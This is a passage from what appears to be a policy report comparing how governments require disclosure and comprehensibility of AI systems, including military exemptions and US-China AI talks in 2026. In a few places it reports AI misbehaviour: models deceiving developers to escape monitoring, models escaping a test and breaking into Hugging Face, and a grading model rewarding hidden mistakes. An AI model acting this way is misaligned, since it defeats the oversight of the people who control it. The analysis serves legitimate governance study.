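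U.S. states have done more to regulate the companies that build the models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

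Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state thus learns when a developer did not know what its model was doing, provided that the developer later notices. California does not test the models itself, but it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its attorney general can sue those that do. Like the Chinese algorithm filing, this relies on companies' own accounts, but employees who report dangers have legal protection and anyone can compare a company's published framework with its conduct.

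New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. Congress could still override both state laws with a federal one.

### Where the interests overlap

Governments agree most about the first level of legibility, which is knowing that a system exists and who runs it. China, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, the EU and the American federal government all keep lists, but the lists cover different things. Britain's includes algorithms used in the Ministry of Justice, but officials there have no comparable list of private chatbots. Chinese officials have a list of more than a thousand chatbots, but the public has no comparable list of the government's own algorithms.

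They also agree on the second level, at least on using documents as a tool. Their forms share many fields, including purpose, data sources, a description of the model and measures against risk. An engineer who had completed a Chinese filing would recognise much of what the EU's AI Office wants. But a common template would not give the public the same access everywhere, because China withholds most of the answers and Britain publishes them.

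Governments agree less at the third level, tested behaviour. China tests chatbots mainly for forbidden content. The EU wants developers to test the most powerful models for systemic risks, and California wants them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Officials from all three could usefully compare methods for testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but they would have little to discuss about how it should answer questions on Chinese history.

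The EU and China both give people some right to an explanation, the fourth level, when an algorithm significantly affects them. A company can satisfy either rule with a simplified account of one decision, and neither rule requires the company to keep the model's written reasoning or show it to officials. No government in this comparison demands the fifth level, an understanding of the mechanism inside a large model. Developers could not comply with such a rule, so it would amount to a ban.

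Governments differ more in their reasons than in the instruments they use. Britain and Canada want citizens to trust the state's use of AI, the EU wants to protect consumers and fundamental rights, and the Chinese Communist Party wants to control information. The exception is the fear that AI might escape human control. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, and China's Safety Governance Framework makes preventing it a principle. Here rival governments want the same kind of information for much the same reason. This shared interest concerns few developers, however, and the Chinese framework is not yet binding.

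## Which AI systems do governments exempt from disclosure?

Most disclosure rules exempt the AI that governments use for war and espionage. Many also exempt models that are still in development or that a company uses only internally. The European Union writes these exemptions into its law, while China gets much the same result by requiring filings only for services open to the public. Armed forces still have good reasons to want AI that their own officers understand, but they can seek it without telling anyone else how their systems work.

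### The scope clauses

| Instrument | Provision | What it exempts or keeps from the public |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 2(3) | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| EU AI Act | Article 2(6) and 2(8) | Systems built only for scientific research; research, testing and development before release |
| EU AI Act | Article 49(4) | Register entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control, which are not public |
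| Council of Europe convention | Article 3(2) | National security activities, if a state chooses |
| Council of Europe convention | Article 3(3) | Most research and development before release |
| Council of Europe convention | Article 3(4) | National defence |
| British register | Exemptions modelled on the Freedom of Information Act | Information too sensitive to publish, for example on security or defence grounds |
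| China's generative AI measures | Article 2 | Any generative AI not offered to the public |

The AI Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the article and the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law. Suppose a company writes software that finds people in aerial photographs. If it sells the software only to an army, the Act does not apply. If it also sells the software to the police, the company must comply, although the army's use stays exempt. If the army later lends its copy to the police, recital 24 makes the police responsible for compliance.

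The recital defends the military exclusion on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges many states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but each government carries out this review itself and need not show anyone the result. In July 2026 the European Union amended other paragraphs of Article 2 of the AI Act but left the military exclusion unchanged.

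Police and border agencies must still register their high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU database that the public can't see. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 49* gives access only to the Commission and certain national authorities. The entries are also shorter. According to the European Commission's *Annex 8*, providers do not submit instructions for use. Providers also leave out the brief description of a system's data and operating logic required for other high-risk systems. An official who opened the entry for a border-control system would learn its name and purpose, but would have to request the technical documentation to find out how it works.

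National security is hard to separate from public security, which is not exempt. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog explains that the two overlap in their definitions and in the agencies responsible for them. An office that investigates both terrorism and ordinary crime has an incentive to call its face-recognition system a national security tool. Article 2(3) requires that an exempt system be used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, so the office should not then use it to look for burglars, but an outsider who does not know that the system exists cannot check. EU data protection law may still apply if the system handles personal data.

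The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has similar exclusions. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. The EU became the first party in May 2026. Article 8 obliges parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, which makes it one of the closest things to a legibility norm in binding international law.

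Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI excludes national defence completely. Under Article 3(2), states may apply the convention to their national security activities but are not required to, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. Both provisions were in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the European Commission (2025) describes the same exclusions in the agreed treaty. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption that applies to any type of organisation. A private company that builds surveillance software for an intelligence agency can therefore fall outside the treaty along with the agency.

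Pi and colleagues explain that Britain's register follows the logic of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 in deciding what is too sensitive to publish. The Act has exemptions for national security (section 24), defence (section 26) and law enforcement (section 31), but a public body must normally weigh the case for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure before using them. Section 23, which protects information from or about the intelligence agencies, has no such test. The register also generally leaves out tools that departments use only for internal analysis or administration, though a department may register one anyway, as the science department did with a chatbot that answers its staff's HR questions.

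The US federal AI inventories leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Registers meant to help citizens monitor their governments therefore contain the least information about the agencies that can arrest people or go to war.

### China's rules start with the public

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have no explicit exemption for the army or the police, but Article 2 exempts their internal systems. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An army unit that trains a language model to plan its supplies therefore doesn't have to file anything under the measures.

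The older rules on recommendation algorithms leave similar gaps, because they require filings only for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. A police network that recognises faces in the street may affect far more people than a small shopping app, but the law requires a filing with the CAC only for the app, because the police network does not recommend content to people or give them a place to organise.

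The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was one of the seven agencies that issued the 2023 measures. Article 16 gives public security departments a role in supervising companies' generative AI, but the police's own surveillance systems fall outside the filing scheme. Officials may well document and test those systems under internal rules, but the results would go to the systems' users and their superiors and would not appear in the public register.

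The exclusion of research and internal use seems deliberate. The law firm Ashurst describes it as a key difference from the draft measures, and notes that the final text leaves unclear whether "the public" means only consumers or includes business customers. In practice the CAC also requires filings for APIs, which resolves part of this ambiguity. A model that only its developer uses is clearly exempt.

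The exemption also limits Article 19, which goes further than filing. It lets inspectors require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and to give them technical assistance. With help from the company's engineers, officials could learn much more than they can from the written self-assessment. But the measures define a provider as an organisation that offers a generative AI service, so inspectors could not use Article 19 to question a laboratory about a model it keeps for itself, although the Chinese state has other ways to put pressure on a domestic company.

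### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, without offering it to the public. The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they have released, so a regulator that examines only public services misses their most capable systems.

Suppose a company trains a new model and uses it internally for months before any release. The model writes software, runs experiments and grades the answers that the company's next chatbot will learn from. If the model tends to give high marks to answers that hide mistakes, and nobody has noticed, the chatbot may learn to hide mistakes too. The CAC's testers would then question the chatbot, probably find its political answers acceptable and issue a filing number, without having received any information about the model that did the grading.

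Internal models can also directly harm people who were never offered them. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. An internal agent may have access to source code, passwords and the computers that train the next model, access that a member of the public would never get. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a model could do.

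The EU's exemptions are more complicated than China's. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, and the European Commission confirms this in its guidance on the Act's scope. But a company can put an AI system into service by using it for its own purposes, so the Act covers some internal systems, such as a tool that a bank builds and uses only to rank its own job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have more freedom. Under Recital 97, the rules for these models should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that does research inside the company could qualify.

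Both European instruments limit their research exemptions. The AI Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions. Its drafters were probably thinking of planned trials, such as a company trying out face recognition in a railway station, though a lawyer might argue that a test becomes a real-world test if the model escapes. Under Article 3(3), the convention still applies to research if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

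California's frontier AI law goes further, requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so Californians cannot read them. Much like a Chinese security self-assessment, the summaries are a disclosure to the authorities, but they concern a kind of model that China's scheme does not cover.

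There are sound arguments for exempting research from disclosure. Recital 25 of the AI Act says that the law should respect the freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. A model in training can change every day, so a detailed filing would soon be out of date. Universities would also spend money on paperwork for systems that nobody outside the laboratory uses. These arguments are convincing for a doctoral student's experiment but much weaker for a company whose unreleased model already works as an agent on important systems, because the company now depends on the model and is no longer just studying it. California separates the two cases by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue, which exempt the student.

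### What armed forces want to understand

Armed forces still have reason to want AI they can understand, even when it is exempt from disclosure. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's behaviour might kill allies or civilians, or start a fight without orders. A supplier may also exaggerate what its system can do, so officers need a way to check before they rely on it.

In February 2020 the U.S. Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". Under this principle, the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it works, and the department's methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable. This is a fairly broad legibility requirement that covers documents and, to some extent, mechanisms, but only for the department's own people.

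The American military's interest in explainable AI predates the principle. From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a programme on the subject. One part dealt with software that picks out events of interest from large amounts of video and other data, so that an intelligence analyst could see why it had chosen them. Another dealt with autonomous systems on simulated missions, where an operator would want to know why a machine had taken a particular action. The programme is good evidence that the military wanted explanations, but it did not solve the problem for today's large models.

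The department's main rules for autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and most recently updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to the whole department. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

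DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, summarizing the directive's other safeguards. The weapons must work as intended, stay within a geographical area, let people stop them and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. An army can check most of this by testing a weapon many times, without learning why it selects one target over another. The directive is therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon wants predictable and controllable weapons, but weaker evidence that it wants weapons whose reasoning people can follow.

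These safeguards may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum directed the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". DefenseScoop reports that it also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. The 2023 text is good evidence of what the department wanted at the time, but it may not reflect the current rules.

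A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary asking how the department would protect American troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. His argument concerns military effectiveness as well as ethics, so officers who do not care about transparency for its own sake might still agree with it.

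The pressure in the other direction is growing. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo has now set deadlines for planning it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command might develop expertise in how autonomous systems fail, but it will also have to field them quickly, and cutting testing is an obvious way to save time.

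There is less evidence about what the Chinese military wants. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for keeping weapons under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI, according to AI Safety in China. It also proposes quality controls and ways to respond to risks. "Controllable" is a weaker demand than "understandable", since an officer can switch off a machine without understanding its reasoning. The white paper is also a diplomatic document aimed at foreign governments, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officers require from their suppliers. They do have the same practical reasons as American officers to avoid weapons that behave unexpectedly.

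A military that understands its own AI may become less willing to explain it to others. Suppose engineers discover that a drone mistakes lorries with a certain paint pattern for ambulances. The drone's operators need to know this, but an enemy who found out could paint its lorries to match. More generally, knowing when a system fails helps an enemy defeat it. Even an army that reached the fourth or fifth level of legibility for its own officers would therefore have a strong reason to tell nothing to its rivals, its public and perhaps most of its own parliament. Military interest in comprehensible AI supports the first half of a legibility norm, that humans should understand these systems, much better than it supports letting anyone check.

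### A human in the decision

China and the United States have twice endorsed human involvement in military decisions at the highest level. When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement covered only that decision.

The second occasion was a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions.

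Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a computer choosing which spare parts to send to an air base. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which would exclude the spare parts and possibly a single drone strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's account is also one government's description of a private conversation, so it is better evidence of what Washington believes it agreed to than of what Beijing believes. The commitment would be considerably firmer if China stated the same scope.

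Neither statement requires the human to understand the AI. An officer might see a building on her screen, labelled "command post" with a confidence score of 94 per cent, and have two minutes to approve or reject a strike. She is involved in the decision and has full authority to refuse, but she cannot see whether the system relied on radio signals, the vehicles outside or a mistake in an old map, so she has little basis for disagreeing with it. If the system has been right the last fifty times, she will probably approve.

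Nuclear weapons raise the same problem more severely. A president could keep sole control over the decision to launch but depend on an AI system to judge whether enemy missiles are coming. The 2024 statement covers the launch decision but does not mention the warning. If nobody can check the system's judgment, a false alarm could leave the president badly misinformed when making that decision.

Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as part of a weapon. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the more specific terms. If a rule covers only the drone, an officer can satisfy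 it by pressing the button, no matter how much of the earlier judgement came from software.

People can also understand an AI system's actions without being able to control them. Investigators might reconstruct from detailed logs why an autonomous drone attacked a convoy, even though nobody could have stopped it at the time. That drone would satisfy a legibility norm but violate a rule requiring human involvement. Governments that want people to make informed decisions need both kinds of rule, but the two presidents have so far endorsed only human control.

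Human involvement could still encourage demand for explanations. An officer who has to answer for a strike will want to know why the machine recommended it, particularly if an inquiry might follow. But her government could give her those explanations without showing them to foreign officials.

### Can governments separate civilian from military AI?

Until recently, a regulator could often tell military AI from civilian AI by looking at the product, because software that steers a missile has few civilian uses. This is harder with a general-purpose language model, which can summarise both a patient's notes and an intercepted message using the same weights.

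The American government encourages this overlap between commercial and military AI. The June 2026 memorandum directs the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to Gallego's office. Companies had already begun adapting their models for government. In June 2025 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for U.S. national security agencies based on the Claude family that it sells to the public. Anthropic said that these models refused less often when working with classified material. A test of the public models would therefore miss differences in how the government versions behave.

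In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Llama is a family of models whose weights the American company Meta publishes. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them once people in another country had downloaded the weights. The Chinese filing rules would not have applied to ChatBIT either, as long as nobody offered it to the public.

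Governments can therefore separate civilian from military uses more easily than they can separate the models. The AI Act covers a system that a company sells for both purposes but exempts the army's use of it. A civilian disclosure rule would then also reveal something about military AI. If a developer documents a model's training and dangerous capabilities for the EU's AI Office, European officials learn about the model underlying any military tool built on it. The documentation would not cover the secret data an army used to train its version, the weapons and sensors it connected, or the orders it gave.

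Public tests of an AI model may predict much of its military version's behaviour if an army uses the model almost unchanged. The results may be misleading after heavy retraining, which an army might do, for example, to remove refusals that the public version needs.

Armed forces could also avoid civilian disclosure rules by paying for separate models. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a version that a developer supplies exclusively for national security purposes, even if it shares most of its weights with a public product. Training a leading model from scratch to keep it off a civilian register would be expensive, and the army would have to go on spending to match commercial developers. As long as that is true, armies will probably continue to adapt commercial models, and rules for civilian AI will cover part of what they use.

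## What have rival governments already agreed about comprehensible AI?

China and the United States have both endorsed texts that call for AI to be transparent or explainable. None of these texts is binding, and the two they supported at the United Nations apply only to civilian AI. In direct talks they have focused on warning each other about incidents, testing models before release and keeping humans in control. They have not agreed that anyone must be able to follow a model's reasoning, and neither has promised to show its systems to the other.

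The table compares the main texts on AI in general. Its last two rows rely on separate accounts published by the American and Chinese governments.

| Text | Transparency or explainability | Human oversight | Who receives information | Binding | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | Yes | In general terms | Users and people affected by a decision | No | Not mentioned |
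| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes, as a subject to address | Yes, as a subject to address | Nobody in particular | No | Not mentioned |
| US-led UN resolution (March 2024) | Yes | Yes | End-users | No | Excluded |
| China-led UN resolution (July 2024) | "Explainable", in the preamble only | No | Nobody in particular | No | Excluded |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | No | The other government, after an incident | No | Not mentioned |
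| Shenzhen meeting (November 2026) | No | Yes, in both accounts | Nobody in particular | No | In the American account only |

### The multilateral texts

The oldest text is also among the most specific. In June 2019, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system's output should get plain information about the factors and logic behind it, so that they can challenge it. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the system gave most weight to two missed payments. This is a modest version of the fourth level of legibility, the reasons for a decision, because a simplified account would be enough.

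In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss the most advanced models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records their admission that the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A legibility norm would address this problem, but the governments did little about it in the declaration. They listed transparency, explainability and human oversight as issues that need attention, along with fairness, privacy and several others.

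They also asked developers to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. Because the request concerns the company's plans, a developer could satisfy it by announcing that it would test its next model for hacking ability, without explaining how the model works. The governments did not specify who should receive the information, and they accepted that approaches might differ with "national circumstances". California's frontier law later required large developers to do something similar.

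The most demanding text is a resolution proposed by the United States, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. China was not among the 55 sponsors listed on the draft ten days earlier, but it had joined them by adoption, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

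In paragraph 6(k) of the draft, the UN General Assembly encourages governments to promote "transparency, predictability, reliability and understandability" in AI systems that make or support decisions affecting end-users, and mentions notice, explanation and human review as ways to do this. Suppose an AI agent moves a woman's savings because it read a rumour that her bank is failing. If her government followed this paragraph, it would want her to know that an AI system made the decision, to receive some explanation and perhaps to have the chance to ask a person to reconsider it. The paragraph would not entitle a foreign government to learn anything about the agent.

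The Assembly only "encourages" all this, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. China had little to lose by agreeing, since its 2022 provisions already required platforms to tell users about algorithms and explain decisions that significantly affected them. The United States had no general federal law requiring this of companies, and the resolution did not commit it to pass one.

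Two other paragraphs covered subjects that came up again in the bilateral talks of 2026. The Assembly encouraged "internationally interoperable" testing before deployment, which would let officials in one country use methods developed in another. It also wanted users and outsiders to have ways to report AI incidents.

The resolution's definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI covers only non-military systems and lists explainability among the qualities that make them trustworthy. The standard therefore does not apply to military AI, such as a drone that selects targets for reasons nobody can explain.

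China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States, according to Razdan, who covered the vote for the *South China Morning Post*. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) copies the American list of qualities, including "explainable", almost word for word, but puts it in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons for acting. The 15 paragraphs that ask for action are mostly about helping developing countries with money, training, technology and infrastructure. The Assembly does not ask anyone to explain a system's decisions or to have a person oversee them.

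This resolution excludes military AI even more plainly, as the Assembly notes that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, nevertheless told reporters that the military side of AI was also very important, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also attacked American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and chips on the same occasion.

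The two resolutions are good evidence that both governments accept "explainable" as a description of good civilian AI. The Assembly did not propose a duty to make AI explainable, so the resolutions are weak evidence that either government would accept one.

Both countries have also agreed to texts on military AI, though these deal more with human involvement than with explanation. In February 2023 they endorsed a call to action from a summit in The Hague. It called for human oversight of military AI but created no legal duties. The presidents' 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. Support for the summit texts has declined since The Hague. China did not endorse the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the one from the third, in Spain in February 2026.

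### China's own proposals

China has published more detailed demands. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and that always remains under human control. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for more explainable and transparent AI and a way to trace AI services. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan at an annual conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in the city. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the 2026 conference on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

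These proposals are closer to a legibility norm than anything China has agreed with the United States. But they leave open who would do the reviewing and tracing. The CAC already has files on the companies behind Chinese chatbots, so China could claim to meet much of this standard without giving foreign officials any information.

The Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan three days before China's. The plan directed American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules, so American support for an organisation based in Shanghai was unlikely. It also called for research into interpretability, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Both governments thus asked for more comprehensible AI in the same week, in plans they wrote separately and partly to counter each other.

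The United States had already become less willing to sign general declarations. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a statement calling for AI to be transparent, among other things, but the United States refused to sign.

### From Geneva to an incident channel

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and the two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

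Trump and Xi revived the idea. After they met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments announced a new dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held its first session when Xi visited Washington in September. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the session took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, so officials negotiating tariffs also discussed AI.

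The main proposal came from U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who suggested in Manhattan on 20 September that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Keeping the chip dispute separate may have made the proposal easier to discuss, since technology restrictions had been one of the main complaints in Geneva.

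Four days later an agreement still looked doubtful. In a post quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. The same day, at the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

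The governments then published what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version, and the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together, and they match closely. Both provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither mentions transparency, explainability or human oversight.

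The channel could still be useful. Suppose a future model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Without a warning, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the U.S. government. If they received a warning and believed it, they would at least know that a company had lost control of a model, and perhaps which company, but not necessarily why the model had broken in.

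A government must also know about an incident before it can send a warning. California's incident reports go to a state agency rather than to the federal government, and China's filings omit models that a laboratory uses only internally. The channel therefore depends on how well each government can oversee its own developers.

In November, neither government had yet stated publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an alert threshold, an official would have to decide whether a failed escape attempt in a laboratory counts as a serious incident, and the two governments might decide differently.

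It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. According to Xinhua, the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a software fault sent an autonomous Chinese drone towards an American ship, officials could reasonably use either route, and neither published version specifies which.

Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. Neither version of the September agreement had mentioned testing. The speech shows what Washington wanted to discuss but does not establish that Beijing had accepted the agenda.

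### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November for about an hour, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had talked about superintelligence and agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

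The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes notes that the ministry did not describe any specific mechanism the leaders had agreed on.

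| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round after September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| China's position in September | Leave AI where it is | Keep AI under human control |
| Safety measures discussed in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Communication and coordination on risks |
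| Human involvement | Humans take part in military decisions | AI always remains under human control |

The difference in names probably matters least. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to a White House statement in September, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's official English texts continued to use "AI". This could cause trouble later if an official argued that the channel did not cover an ordinary chatbot because it was not a superintelligence.

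The disagreement over guardrails is harder to interpret. Official accounts of summits are selective, so Xinhua's silence does not prove that Xi rejected them. But Trump admitted that he and Xi had not defined the term, which suggests that they shared a general wish but had not settled on any particular measure. Both could have endorsed "minimum guardrails" with Xi thinking of controls on chatbots' political content and Trump of safeguards against cyberattacks.

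The two accounts of human involvement also describe different commitments. Bessent's version, which he gave the day after the meeting, concerns military decisions. Xi's formula applies to all AI but does not specify any decision a person must make. Neither requires the person in control to understand the system.

On the same day, Trump opposed international regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders, and they do differ on multilateral rules. But Trump's two statements are compatible if he wants an informal understanding between two powers without an international regulator. If so, China's proposed organisation has little chance of American support, but the dialogue and the incident channel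 can continue.

Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. The three issued a "peace declaration" promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report no commitment on AI. Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

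*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could define the guardrails there, but the dispute over technology continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

### What the texts leave out

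None of these texts requires that people be able to understand a model's reasoning or plans. The UN's "understandability" comes closest, but the Assembly did not define it, and the G20 principle is about explaining an output after the event. In the savings example, a bank could satisfy both by telling the woman that the agent had reacted to a report about her bank's finances. Nobody would have to show her or an official the plan the agent formed before it moved the money.

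A rule about plans would have to require readable, protected records of agents' reasoning and name someone with the right to read them. That person could be an official in the developer's own country, so even a fairly strict rule would not have to require disclosure to a rival.

Neither government has agreed to show its AI systems to the other. The September channel is the only one of these arrangements that would pass information about a particular AI system directly between them, and only after an incident. An official who received an alert about the other country's model would have no agreed right to see its logs, test results or weights.

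The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described might help each government learn more about how its own country's AI behaves. For example, if American officials explained how they check whether a model resists shutdown, Chinese officials could run the same test on models in China, and vice versa. But either government could share its methods and keep its results secret.

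## Could a shared interest in domestic control support an international rule?

China and the United States both want some control over AI at home, though they have not promised to show each other their AI systems. This shared interest could support an international rule on civilian AI, but each government would probably do much of what the rule required anyway. A rival's promise would matter more for military AI, but the desire for domestic control gives governments much less reason to agree to a rule on military systems.

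### The argument in four steps

The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. Each state wants AI that it can oversee.
2. A state can oversee AI only if people can understand the systems.
3. A rule requiring comprehensible AI would therefore cost each state little, since it wants such systems anyway.
4. A state that can inspect its own companies can keep the promises it makes about them.

If all four steps hold, rivals could agree on a legibility norm without trusting each other much.

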